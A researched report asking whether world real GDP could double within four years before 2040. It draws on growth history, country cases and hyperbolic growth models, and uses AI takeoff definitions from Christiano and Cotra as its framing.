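# Could world real GDP double within four years before 2040? Growth history and the conditions for an acceleration

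## What would a four-year doubling of world output be?

World output, also called gross world product, is the inflation-adjusted value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year. It grows by about 3% in an ordinary year, which means it doubles every 20 to 25 years. Some researchers think artificial intelligence could shorten this to a few years if machines could do most of the work that people now do, including designing better machines. Other researchers, among them many economists, expect the tasks that machines cannot do, or cannot do quickly, to keep growth much closer to its present rate. A four-year doubling, a convenient marker for this disagreement, happens in any year in which world output is at least twice its level four years earlier. The question is whether such a year will come before 2040.

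### Output, prices and exchange rates

The usual measure of a single country's output is gross domestic product (GDP). *Unpacking China's GDP*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines it as the total market value of the finished goods and services produced within a country's borders in a given period. Only finished goods are included, to avoid double counting. If a bakery buys flour for $1 and sells the loaf for $3, GDP rises by $3, not $4, because the price of the loaf already includes the flour. The notes to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* define the same total as the sum of the value each producer adds to the inputs it buys. According to those notes, GDP includes no deduction for equipment that wears out or natural resources that run down, so a country that builds a billion dollars' worth of computer chips adds the full billion to GDP even if it scraps them three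 years later.

Output here means real output, which excludes the effect of price changes, because high worldwide inflation could double output in current dollars within four years even if the world produced nothing extra. The two measures differ widely even in a quiet year. World output in current dollars rose 6%, from $111.7 trillion in 2024 to $118.4 trillion in 2025, according to the World Bank. Real growth at market exchange rates was 2.9%, according to the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). Inflation and currency movements account for the difference.

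Adding up countries' output also requires converting it into a common currency. Statisticians can use market exchange rates, the prices at which currencies trade, or purchasing power parity (PPP), which compares what money buys in each country. A haircut costs far less in India than in Switzerland, though it is much the same haircut. PPP values the two more equally, so poorer countries make up a larger share of world output at PPP. The World Bank's *ICP 2021*, from its programme for comparing prices across countries, found that high-income economies' share of world GDP is nearly sixteen percentage points higher at market rates than at PPP.

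The choice between PPP and market exchange rates also affects the growth rate. The IMF's headline figure for world growth uses PPP weights, which give poorer countries a larger share of world output. Because those countries have been growing faster, the 2025 figure is 3.4% with PPP weights and 2.9% at market rates. Output would double in about 21 years at the first rate and 24 at the second.

### The required growth rate

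A doubling is an increase of 100%, so it is tempting to divide by four and conclude that the economy must grow 25% a year. That is too much, because growth compounds: each year's increase builds on the increases before it. Four years at 25% would multiply output by 2.44. The rate g that exactly doubles output solves

(1 + g)^4 = 2, so g = 2^(1/4) − 1 = 0.189, or 18.9% a year.

Economists often work with logarithms instead, because they turn the multiplication into addition. The log growth rate is the change in the natural logarithm of output, usually multiplied by 100 and expressed in log points. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so a doubling always takes 69.3 log points, however long it lasts. Over four years, that is 17.3 log points a year. Dividing 69.3 by the annual log growth rate gives the doubling time in years. Log and percentage growth rates are almost equal when growth is slow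 (3% growth is 2.96 log points), but the gap widens at high rates, so comparing forecasts requires knowing which measure each one uses.

| Growth per year | Log points per year | Doubling time | Output after four years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 3.1 | 22.7 years | 1.13 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 7.3 years | 1.46 |
| 18.9% | 17.3 | 4.0 years | 2.00 |
| 30% | 26.2 | 2.6 years | 2.86 |
| 100% | 69.3 | 1.0 year | 16.00 |

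The top row is the IMF's October forecast for 2026, as ABC News reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). World output would have to grow about six times as fast as that to double in four years.

Growth would not have to be even. Rates of 8%, 14%, 22% and 34% in successive years would also double output, since 1.08 × 1.14 × 1.22 × 1.34 = 2.01. A path of this kind seems more likely than a jump from 3% straight to 18.9%, because factories and power stations take time to build. It would also make the doubling hard to predict from output figures alone. In this example, output is only 50% above its starting level after three years, and about half of the total increase comes in the final year.

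### What "before 2040" means

World output figures are totals for whole calendar years. The rest of this report uses the strict reading of the question, under which the entire four-year window must close before 2040. The last possible window therefore has 2035 as its base year and ends with 2039. For a doubling in that window, output in 2039 must be at least twice output in 2035, which depends on the growth rates of 2036 through 2039.

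On a looser reading, the window only has to begin before 2040, so the base year could be as late as 2039 and the doubling could finish in 2043. Four extra years is a long time when the technology in question is changing quickly. Suppose growth stayed ordinary through 2036 and then followed the uneven path above from 2037 to 2040, with the 34% year falling in 2040. Output would have doubled between 2036 and 2040, which meets the looser reading but is a year too late for the strict one.

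Published forecasts differ on this point, though not always explicitly. On the forecasting site Metaculus, WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, set a deadline of "before 2050" and scheduled the question to resolve on 1 January 2050, which fits the strict reading. *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* applies a similar threshold to a statistical model of long-run growth, but its date of about 2037 is the year the doubling starts. On the model's median path, the doubling finishes only around 2040, so the 2037 date is not directly comparable with the Metaculus deadline.

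### Where the threshold came from

The four-year figure comes from a debate about how abruptly AI would change the world. Researchers use "takeoff" to mean AI's shift from a minor influence to an overwhelming one. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs as slow if they took decades or centuries, moderate if they took months or years, and fast if they took minutes to days. But AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* points out that it was usually unclear what would have to happen for a takeoff to have occurred.

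In February 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of slow takeoff that anyone could check against economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The word "complete" matters because output that doubles in a single year, and has not been falling, has also doubled over the four years ending with that year. Christiano therefore requires the four-year interval to end before the one-year interval starts. The world would then have had several years of extraordinary but still survivable change, with time for governments and companies to react, before the most extreme growth arrived. Even a "slow" takeoff would involve growth far faster than any the world economy has known.

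Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) turned the definition into a forecasting question the following month. That question is about the order of two events, so a probability for it gives little information about whether either will happen by a particular date. The 2040 question is in one respect easier to satisfy, because the order doesn't matter. If output stayed on trend until 2038 and then doubled within 2039, Christiano would call the takeoff fast, but output would still have doubled within four years.

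Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, arrived at nearly the same number from economic history. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, Cotra described transformative AI as software with as much impact as the industrial or agricultural revolution, and quantified this as a tenfold acceleration of growth. The factor of ten comes from the industrial revolution. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Cotra put growth at roughly 0.1% a year before it and roughly 1% a year after. Ten times today's growth is about 20–30% a year, the range Open Philanthropy gives in its study of explosive growth. Four years at 20% multiply output by 2.07, so even the bottom of the range is enough for a doubling. Cotra's rule of thumb is therefore that if transformative AI arrives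 in year Y, the world economy more than doubles by year Y + 4.

The rule assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable to do so. Laws, public resistance or slow-moving firms could break that assumption. Transformative AI in Cotra's sense could therefore exist in 2035 without output doubling by 2039, so the two dates are not interchangeable. People who worry about AI risk also raise a different objection. *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* quotes Cotra's definition but disagrees with it. On this view, planners should care about the moment after which nobody can change the outcome, which may well come years before the growth, though it could also come years after. This is a fair criticism of using output as a warning signal, but it does not affect the economic question of whether output could double in four years.

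Much of the later literature uses a higher threshold, growth of 30% a year, which it calls "explosive growth". *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines it as a year in which world output exceeds 130% of its maximum over all previous years. Comparing output with its previous maximum excludes growth that is only recovery from a crash. In the pandemic, for example, world output fell 2.7% in 2020 and rose 6.7% in 2021 by the IMF's figures, but that left it only 3.8% above its 2019 level. The four-year definition doesn't exclude recoveries, but a recovery alone could produce a doubling only if the world had first lost half its output.

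Sustained growth of 30% a year is clearly a stricter standard than a four-year doubling, since it would double output in 2.6 years. But explosive growth requires only one such year, and one year at 30% with three at 3% leaves output just 42% higher after four years. An economy growing steadily at 20% would double every four years without ever counting as explosive. If growth rises by a few percentage points a year, the four-year doubling comes first, possibly by several years, but if growth jumps suddenly, the 30% year comes first. Forecasts of explosive growth are therefore useful evidence about a four-year doubling, but their probabilities do not carry over unchanged.

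### How fast would the leading countries have to grow?

A doubling of world output could be very uneven across countries. Those that develop and deploy advanced AI first might accelerate years before the rest, so it matters how fast they would have to grow for world output to double without an acceleration elsewhere.

Let s be the leading country's share of world output in the base year, and let F be the factor by which its output multiplies over the four years. Suppose everyone else keeps growing at 3% a year, which multiplies their output by 1.03^4 = 1.126. World output doubles if

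sF + 1.126(1 − s) = 2.

If the leading economy starts with 26% of world output (s = 0.26), slightly above the United States' present share at market exchange rates, it must grow about 4.5-fold in four years (F = 4.49), or about 46% a year. It would then produce 58% of world output.

Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which charts IMF forecasts, puts 2026 output at $32.64 trillion for the United States, $21.55 trillion for China and a little over $128 trillion for the world. At PPP, China's economy is larger, with 19.6% of the world total in 2025 compared with 14.6% for the United States, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix*. Putting these shares into the equation gives the following requirements. The shares will shift somewhat by 2035, but not enough to change the requirements substantially.

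| Leading economy | Share of world output | Output must multiply by | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, market rates | 25.5% | 4.6 | 46% |
| United States and China, market rates | 42.3% | 3.2 | 34% |
| United States, PPP | 14.6% | 7.1 | 63% |
| United States and China, PPP | 34.2% | 3.7 | 39% |

In 2025 the US economy grew 2.1% and China's 5.0%. Even Guyana, a very small economy in an oil boom, falls short of the top row. Its output reached about 3.8 times its 2020 level by 2024, based on the IMF's growth rates.

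The assumption of 3% growth elsewhere is probably too pessimistic if the largest economy is booming, because other countries would sell to it and copy its methods. If the rest of the world grew at 10% a year, a leader with a 26% share would need to grow at 37% a year instead of 46%, which is still about twice the required world average. If the leader grew at only 18.9% while everyone else stayed at 3%, world output would rise by 35% over the four years. That is roughly 8% a year, far faster than past growth but well short of the rate needed for a doubling.

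If a boom were confined to one country, whether world output doubled could also depend on how countries' outputs are added up. If the United States multiplied its output by 4.5 over four years while other countries grew at 3% a year, world output would double at market exchange rates but rise by only about 62% at PPP.

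## How fast has output doubled in the past?

World output has never come close to doubling in four years. Its fastest doubling on record took 14 years, from 1959 to 1973, and doublings since then have taken about 20 years. Before 1800, a doubling took a century or more, though figures that old are partly guesswork. Some countries have grown much faster, and a few small ones have doubled their output within four years, but they relied on sources of growth that the whole world could not use at once.

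### Two thousand years of doublings

Few researchers have tried to measure world output over very long periods. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a review of the available data, found only two attempts that came close to best practice, one by the economist Brad De Long and one begun by the economic historian Angus Maddison and continued by the Maddison Project. Newer charts mostly join existing series. For instance, Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2026) uses World Bank figures from 1990 onwards, extends them back to 1820 with the Maddison Project's growth rates, and uses Maddison's own last database for earlier centuries.

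The table below shows each doubling of world output, measured at PPP, since the start of the common era. The figures up to 1998 are Maddison's. *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D* covers eleven selected years, and *The World Economy* (Maddison, 2001) adds annual figures from 1950. Where a doubling ended between two of the selected years, its date assumes steady growth between them. The last two rows also draw on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), a study of long-run growth for Open Philanthropy. The study puts output in 2019 at $73.6 trillion in 1990 dollars, twice the level of 2000.

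| Start | End | Length in years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c. 1376 | c. 1,375 | 0.05% |
| c. 1376 | c. 1719 | c. 343 | 0.2% |
| c. 1719 | c. 1838 | c. 119 | 0.6% |
| c. 1838 | c. 1889 | c. 51 | 1.4% |
| c. 1889 | c. 1924 | c. 34 | 2.0% |
| c. 1924 | 1954 | c. 31 | 2.3% |
| 1954 | 1969 | 15 | 4.8% |
| 1969 | 1989 | 20 | 3.6% |
| 1989 | c. 2009 | c. 20 | 3.5% |
| c. 2009 | unfinished in 2025 | more than 16 | below 4.4% |

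Christiano, whose definition of slow takeoff introduced the four-year threshold, made a similar list from one version of De Long's figures. Those doublings take 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years, the last ending in 1995. The two lists broadly agree from the nineteenth century onwards, allowing for different start years, but the first doubling ends around 1000 in Christiano's list and around 1376 in the table. Christiano also treated the doubling after 1995 as unfinished in 2017. That seems to be a mistake, since output passed twice its 1995 level in about 2013 on Maddison's and Roodman's figures.

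### The fastest doubling and the slowdown since

Each window in the table begins where the previous one ended, so the table can miss the fastest stretch. Across all starting years in Maddison's annual figures, the fastest doubling began in 1959 and took slightly over 14 years. Output in 1973 was 1.9995 times its 1959 level. Christiano's 15-year doubling, from 1960 to 1975, covers nearly the same period. In De Long's preferred figures, which count the arrival of new kinds of goods as extra growth, the fastest doubling took about 13 years, from around 1958 to 1971.

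World output grew fastest in 1964, at 7.2%. More than a percentage point of that came from the Soviet Union, where output jumped 13% after falling the year before. The pandemic rebound of 2021 came close, at 6.7%.

World real GDP grew faster from 1962 to 1966 than in any other four-year period in history, rising 24%, or 5.6% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 18.9% a year. In log points, the increase was 21.7, less than a third of the 69.3 needed to double.

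Growth then slowed. Maddison's figures show world output rising 4.9% a year between 1950 and 1973 but only 3.0% between 1973 and 1998. Much of the boom had come from countries rebuilding after the war or adopting technology already in use in the United States, which they could do only once. Western Europe's growth fell from 4.8% a year to 2.1%, and Japan's from 9.3% to 3.0%. In the former Soviet Union, output was 25% lower in 1998 than in 1973. China's growth offset part of this, and world output at PPP still doubled between 2000 and 2019.

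At market exchange rates, which give fast-growing poorer countries less weight, the slowdown looks sharper. *Constant GDP per capita for the World* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed's data service FRED, republishes the World Bank's figures for output per person. Multiplied by Maddison's population totals, these figures show total output doubling in 15 years, from 1960 to 1975, and again in 23 years, by 1998. Output per person took 37 years to double, from 1960 to 1997. It grew 3.1% a year up to 1973 and 1.5% a year from 1973 to 2024.

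The rest of the growth came from population. Roodman notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. With population growing at about 1% a year, a four-year doubling would require output per person to rise by almost 18% a year, more than ten times its average pace since 1973.

### How reliable are the early figures?

Before the Second World War, only ten countries had official estimates of national income. For earlier centuries, researchers multiply an estimate of population by an estimate of output per person. For 10,000 BCE, for example, Roodman multiplies 4 million people by $400 a year, Maddison's value for bare subsistence, to get $1.6 billion. Most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, so changes in output up to then mostly reflect changes in population.

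De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, estimated earlier output per person indirectly, from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, world population grew faster when output per person was higher. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more output per person. De Long assumed that this relationship also held in earlier times. A burst of population growth therefore raises estimated GDP both by adding people and by raising estimated output per person.

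De Long's preferred version also adjusts for new goods. By a rough estimate, three-quarters of today's spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so De Long multiplied the growth in output per person since then by four. With this adjustment, output per person rises more than thirtyfold between 1800 and 2000, compared with about eightfold without it. Christiano used the unadjusted version, which is called "ex-Nordhaus" after the economist William Nordhaus, who had argued that standard measures miss the value of new goods.

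All of these methods depend on the population figures. The usual source is Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), the economic historian Timothy Guinnane argues that its numbers for years before 1500 are, for most countries, "little more than guesses". McEvedy and Jones admit that they have nothing on which to base calculations for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, yet they still give totals for the region. Guinnane also points to suspiciously regular patterns in the atlas. Austria gains exactly 250,000 people every fifty years between 1650 and 1800, and 35% of countries have the same growth figure for the period from year 1 to 1000. He quotes another economic historian, Gregory Clark, who called the atlas "largely a work of imagination" for the years before 1820.

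Guinnane points out that McEvedy and Jones often estimated a place's population from the kind of economy they thought it had, so using their populations to estimate output is partly circular. Guinnane also notes that they defended their world total for year 1 by saying that it fitted an exponentially rising curve, so the shape of early growth in their data is partly assumed.

Maddison corrected some of this, but by Guinnane's count he changed only 23% of the atlas's country figures for the year 1000, compared with 40% of those for 1500. Agreement between sources is also weak evidence that they are accurate, because McEvedy and Jones knew the earlier world totals and took them into account. De Long found that most published series were close together, but warned that this did not mean they were correct, "just that they are the same".

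Ancient China and Rome conducted censuses, so the early figures have some factual basis. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, accepts that certainty fades quickly further back in time but maintains that the estimates still "contain information". That seems right only for some purposes.

The dates of the early doublings are sensitive to the estimate of output in year 1. If output that year was a quarter lower than Maddison's figure, the first doubling ended around 1184 instead of 1376, and the second around 1576 instead of 1719. An error of that size would not be surprising for the Roman period, and it is enough to explain much of the gap between the table and Christiano's list.

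It is much more certain that early growth was slow, because an error in the starting figure has little effect on the average rate over eighteen centuries. On Maddison's figures, output grew about 0.11% a year between year 1 and 1820. If the starting figure were wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the average would still lie between 0.07% and 0.14%. World output grew 3.9% a year between 1950 and 1998, so there is no serious doubt that growth accelerated greatly.

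The data cannot show whether growth sped up gradually over millennia or stayed almost flat and then jumped. This is a problem for models that extrapolate from the long series, because their forecasts depend on which of these happened.

The figures since 1950 are far better, though some are still guesses. In Maddison's tables, North Korea's output per person equals South Korea's to the dollar every year until 1973, and then stays at exactly $2,841 until 1991. North Korea made up about 0.3% of world output in 1973, so errors in its figures hardly affect the total. The fastest doubling, the best four years and the later slowdown don't depend on any ancient or medieval population estimate.

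### Has output ever sped up without warning?

Christiano's condition for a slow takeoff is that output completes a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling. The condition can be applied to any period of history by checking whether each doubling in n years came after a complete doubling in 4n years or less. AI Impacts applied this test to a Wikipedia series that draws mostly on De Long and found two exceptions, both ancient.

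- Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled within 4,000 years.
- It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period that includes the beginnings of farming, apparently without an earlier doubling within 24,000 years.

Output doubled in the three centuries after 1300, although it had not doubled in the previous 1,200 years. This case narrowly fails to qualify because output had already doubled over the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Some of the growth after 1300 was also recovery, since output had fallen between 1100 and 1300.

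According to a May 2020 note on the AI Impacts page, its spreadsheet is "temporarily wrong". Both exceptions also appear in De Long's own table, but they rest on the weakest numbers in the series. Output doubles between 4000 BC and 3000 BC almost entirely because the table's estimate of world population doubles, from a round 7 million to a round 14 million.

A four-year doubling would not be a third exception, because the test requires only an earlier doubling that took 16 years or less, and output doubled between 1959 and 1973. A one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it would be an exception, the first for about 5,000 years. The test does not indicate when the next acceleration might come, or whether one will. A drop in doubling time from 20 years to 4 would still be unusual. It would be a fivefold drop, whereas the sharpest from one doubling to the next since 1719 was by a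 factor of 2.3, from 119 years to 51.

### Countries that grew faster

Individual countries have grown far faster than the world as a whole. The table shows some of the fastest four-year periods, with the world's record and the required rate for comparison. The US figures come from official national accounts, Guyana's from IMF growth rates, and the rest from Maddison.

| Economy | Period | Rise in output | Growth per year | Main source of growth |
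|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 1965–69 | 300% | 41% | Oil exports |
| Guyana | 2020–24 | about 280% | about 40% | Oil exports |
| *Required for a doubling* | | *100%* | *18.9%* | |
| United States | 1939–43 | 78% | 15.5% | Idle capacity, war orders |
| Hong Kong | 1961–65 | 69% | 14.0% | Catch-up |
| Singapore | 1967–71 | 66% | 13.4% | Catch-up |
| Japan | 1966–70 | 56% | 11.8% | Catch-up |
| South Korea | 1965–69 | 56% | 11.8% | Catch-up |
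| China | 1962–66 | 50% | 10.7% | Recovery from famine |
| China | 1981–85 | 46% | 9.9% | Catch-up, market reforms |
| Germany | 1950–73 average | 25% per four years | 5.7% | Rebuilding, then catch-up |
| *World* | *1962–66* | *24%* | *5.6%* | |

The United States in the Second World War is the most striking case, because it was already one of the world's largest economies. According to FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2025), output rose 78% between 1939 and 1943, and 77% between 1940 and 1944. The Depression had left factories and workers idle. Output had fallen 26% between 1929 and 1933, and by 1939 it was only 10% above its 1929 level. War orders put the idle capacity to use and drew in people who had not worked for pay. When the orders stopped, output fell 12% in 1946, and it did not pass its 1944 level until 1951.

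The world economy cannot grow this way because it does not have a similar amount of slack. Even the rebound from the pandemic did not set a growth record, because the slump was too shallow.

Japan, South Korea, Hong Kong and Singapore grew by adopting machines and methods that richer countries had already developed, and by investing heavily in factories, ports and housing. This catch-up growth slows as a country approaches the technological frontier, as Japan's did after 1973. (Maddison's figure for South Korea jumps 32% in 1971, but that looks like a change in the underlying data, so the table leaves it out.)

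China's entry for 1962–66 is mostly a rebound from the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, when output fell 21% between 1959 and 1961. The early 1980s are a better guide to how fast catch-up growth could be in China. The country's official statistics show faster growth in the reform era than Maddison's estimates do, but still well short of a doubling in four years.

Catch-up could still add a lot to world growth, since most people live in countries far less productive than the United States. But it probably could not double world output in four years by itself. If every country except the United States matched Hong Kong's growth in its best four years at the same time, while the US economy grew at 3% a year, world output at PPP would rise by about 61%.

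Postwar West Germany combined catch-up with rebuilding. *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D* treats the two German states as one and puts German output in 1950 only 12% above its 1913 level. By 1973 output had grown to 3.6 times its 1950 level, and West Germany grew fastest early in that period. Restoring a damaged economy is easier than building a new one because much of the skill and organisation survives the destruction of buildings.

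Kuwait's output grew to 2.6 times its 1991 level by 1995, but this was a rebound after the Iraqi invasion and the Gulf War had cut output by more than half. The world economy could rebound in this way only after comparable destruction.

The two economies in the table that did double were small and had just begun to export oil. Equatorial Guinea, which developed offshore fields in the 1990s, also more than doubled its output within four years. In such cases, foreign companies bring the equipment and expertise, the rest of the world buys the oil, and a single project can outweigh everything else the country produces. Oman accounted for only 0.02% of world output in 1969, even after its output had quadrupled. Output in Saudi Arabia, a much larger producer, rose only 82% in its best four years, 1970–74, even with an oil boom. The world as a whole has no outside customer, and if every country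 opened new oil fields at once, the price of oil would collapse.

Apart from the oil exporters, the wartime United States has the fastest growth in the table. If every country matched that pace at the same time, world output would rise by only 78% in four years.

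## Does long-run growth history point to another acceleration by 2040?

Long-run growth history points only weakly to another acceleration by 2040. Growth has sped up enormously over the past ten thousand years, so another acceleration would have precedents, and the best-known statistical model of the long record puts a four-year doubling in the mid-2030s. But that date depends on the assumption that output was already growing 7% a year in 2020. With a starting rate of 3%, the same equation puts the doubling around 2070. The record is more useful as a guide to why growth accelerated, why it stopped accelerating, and what might make it accelerate again.

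### Three readings of the record

Much of the dispute concerns one equation. If y is world output,

growth rate = s × y^B.

The constant s sets the pace of growth, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If B is 0, the growth rate never changes, which is ordinary exponential growth. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. Any B above 0 gives hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite period, so modeled output reaches infinity at a definite date.

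In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this kind to two thousand years of population estimates. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, which Roodman takes to be a joke. The projection soon went wrong, because population growth peaked in 1968.

The economist Michael Kremer explained the equation in 1993 by arguing that more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people. He fitted the equation to population estimates going back a million years and, in the version Roodman describes, found a B of 1.22. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found that the growth rate in De Long's output data rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy, which corresponds to a B of about 1.

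Kremer also compared five regions that were isolated from one another for thousands of years: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. A perfect match among five regions would occur by chance once in 120 times. But population may not be the whole explanation. Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that Eurasia also seems to have had better plants and animals for farming than Australia. The comparison is decent evidence that larger populations develop technology faster, but it does not show that growth followed any particular curve.

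The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998) fits two million years of output with three phases (hunting, farming and industry), each with a constant growth rate. Each phase multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. A similar jump would cut a 15-year doubling time to about 55 days. Hanson writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a phase might begin within a century. His June 1998 post, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, put the shift within about 50 years and gave a wider range for the new doubling time, from one month to four years.

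A four-year doubling is therefore the slowest outcome in Hanson's range. But the forecast is based on only two earlier jumps, and its timing is imprecise. World output grew about 99-fold between 1820 and 2019, according to Roodman's figures. At 3% a year, it would reach 200 times its 1820 level in about 2043 and 400 times in about 2066, and either multiple could count as "a few hundred". If the industrial phase began in 1700 instead, output is already more than 200 times its starting level.

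The remaining reading is that the growth rate rose once, around the industrial revolution, and then levelled off. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) reviews the evidence on premodern growth and favours a single slow increase in the growth rate between about 1500 and 1900. Garfinkel also doubts that new ideas were the main source of growth before the industrial revolution, which would undermine Kremer's explanation. The review mostly tests whether B equals 1, and rejects that value. It does not rule out values between 0 and 1, which still produce accelerating growth.

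Charles Jones's 2001 model combines elements of these accounts. As in Kremer's work, a larger population produces more ideas, which in turn support a larger population. But technological progress also speeds up around the industrial revolution because a larger share of people do research. Families have fewer children once incomes are high enough, and growth then stops accelerating.

The ancient data are too rough to show whether growth accelerated over millennia or only in a single industrial transition. Davidson accepts that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600, which would remove most of the long acceleration that the hyperbolic reading is based on. *A note on historical economic growth*, by Holden Karnofsky, calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit for acceleration. A single industrial transition would not rule out another, but it would give no reason to expect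 one by 2040, and only the hyperbolic reading produces a fairly specific date.

### How Roodman's model works

Roodman gives the most careful version of the hyperbolic reading. His model starts with the equation above and adds random shocks at every moment, using mathematics that economists developed for pricing financial options. The shocks have lasting effects because growth depends on the economy's size, so a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. The model also allows for decay, such as lost knowledge, but the estimated rate is close to zero.

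Roodman then fits the model to 35 estimates of world output between 10,000 BCE and 2019, using only one per decade after 1950 and giving the ancient ones less weight. Given output in one year, the model assigns a probability to every possible level of output at the next date in the series. He chooses the values of s, B and the other parameters that make the actual series most probable.

The result is a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by about 46%. With output in billions of 1990 dollars, s is 0.000147, so the equation gives the following growth rate for 2019:

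0.000147 × 73,640^0.552 = 0.071, or about 7% a year.

Starting from 2019 output, the model reaches infinite output at a median date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the fitted model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. That figure assumes the equation is right, so it does not measure how likely explosive growth is in the real world.

Roodman does not expect infinite output either, because inventions take time to spread and the economy depends on a limited flow of energy and natural resources. In one of Roodman's simulations, growth uses up natural resources, and output shoots up and then collapses. Roodman takes the projection of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run and could either boom or crash.

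The median date also depends on the choice of data. If the model uses every year after 1950 instead of one year per decade, B falls to 0.43 and the median date moves from 2047 to 2073. Roodman mildly prefers using one year per decade, because short-run ups and downs in annual data could hide the long-run tendency to accelerate. That is reasonable, but a choice about recent data, the best part of the series, moves the date by 26 years, which is a reason not to rely much on it. Changing the ancient figures by as much as their estimated uncertainty moves the date by only three or four years.

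### Has the model predicted well?

The table compares the growth rate that the equation gives at the start of each period, ignoring shocks, with the average rate that followed. Both columns use Roodman's output series and are in log points a year.

| Period | Rate from the equation | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1600 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 1950–1960 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
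| 1970–1980 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 2000–2010 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0 | 3.5 |

The equation's growth rates are much too low for the industrial revolution and the postwar boom. Since about 1980 they have been too high, and the gap has widened because the equation's rate kept rising as output grew, while the actual growth rate did not.

Roodman tested this more formally by fitting the model only to the data before each observation and checking where that observation fell in the range of outcomes the model predicted. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile. All four observations since 1990 were low, between the 20th and 30th percentiles according to Davidson. A single observation in that range would be unremarkable. But if the model were right, its errors should not come in long runs on the same side, and Roodman's statistical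 test finds that they do.

The forecast date has also moved later as new data have been added. When Roodman stopped the series in 2000, the median date for infinite output was 2031, or 2022 using De Long's figures. Adding nineteen more years of data to Roodman's series moved the median sixteen years later, to 2047.

Growth in the richest economies fits the hyperbolic pattern even worse than world growth does. Output per person in the United States has grown by a little under 2% a year since 1870, with no lasting acceleration. World growth rose for longer, partly because poorer countries were catching up. Davidson judges that the richest economies' departure from the pattern is two to three times as large as the departure in world output, whether measured in years or in how much output grew while it lasted.

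### When would the doubling come?

The equation also gives a date for a four-year doubling. Without shocks, the growth rate is 1/(B × T) when T years remain before the date of infinity. Over the next four years, output multiplies by

(T/(T − 4))^(1/B).

With B at 0.55, this equals 2 when T is 12.6, so the doubling begins 12.6 years before modeled GDP becomes infinite. Annual log growth rises from about 14.4% at the start of the four years to about 21% at the end, averaging the 17.3% needed to double GDP.

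What remains is to choose a starting growth rate. The table shows how much this choice and the value of B affect the result.

| Version of the equation | Starting growth | First four-year doubling |
|---|---|---|
| B = 0.55, model's own growth rate | 7% in 2020 | 2034–2038 |
| B = 0.55, close to actual growth | 3% in 2020 | 2069–2073 |
| B = 0.43, from annual postwar data | 4.4% in 2019 | 2057–2061 |
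| B = 1, close to actual growth | 3% in 2020 | 2046–2050 |

Only the path in the top row meets the deadline. On that path, growth would have been almost 9% in 2025, but it was actually 3.4% at PPP. This gap matters because in hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises most slowly at the start. With B at 0.55, it takes about 35 years to rise from 3% to 7%, but only another 14 to reach the level at which the four-year doubling begins. The model starts at 7%, so it skips the slow rise from 3%.

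If growth started at 3% in 2020, B would have to be about 1.6 for output to double between 2035 and 2039. That is almost three times Roodman's estimate and well above Kremer's.

Using a ruler on Roodman's published chart, Daniel Kokotajlo read off a doubling from about 2037 to 2040, which agrees with the top row of the table. That doubling takes three years, so on an accelerating path it comes after the first four-year doubling. Kokotajlo's dates and the table's top row depend on the same assumption about current growth.

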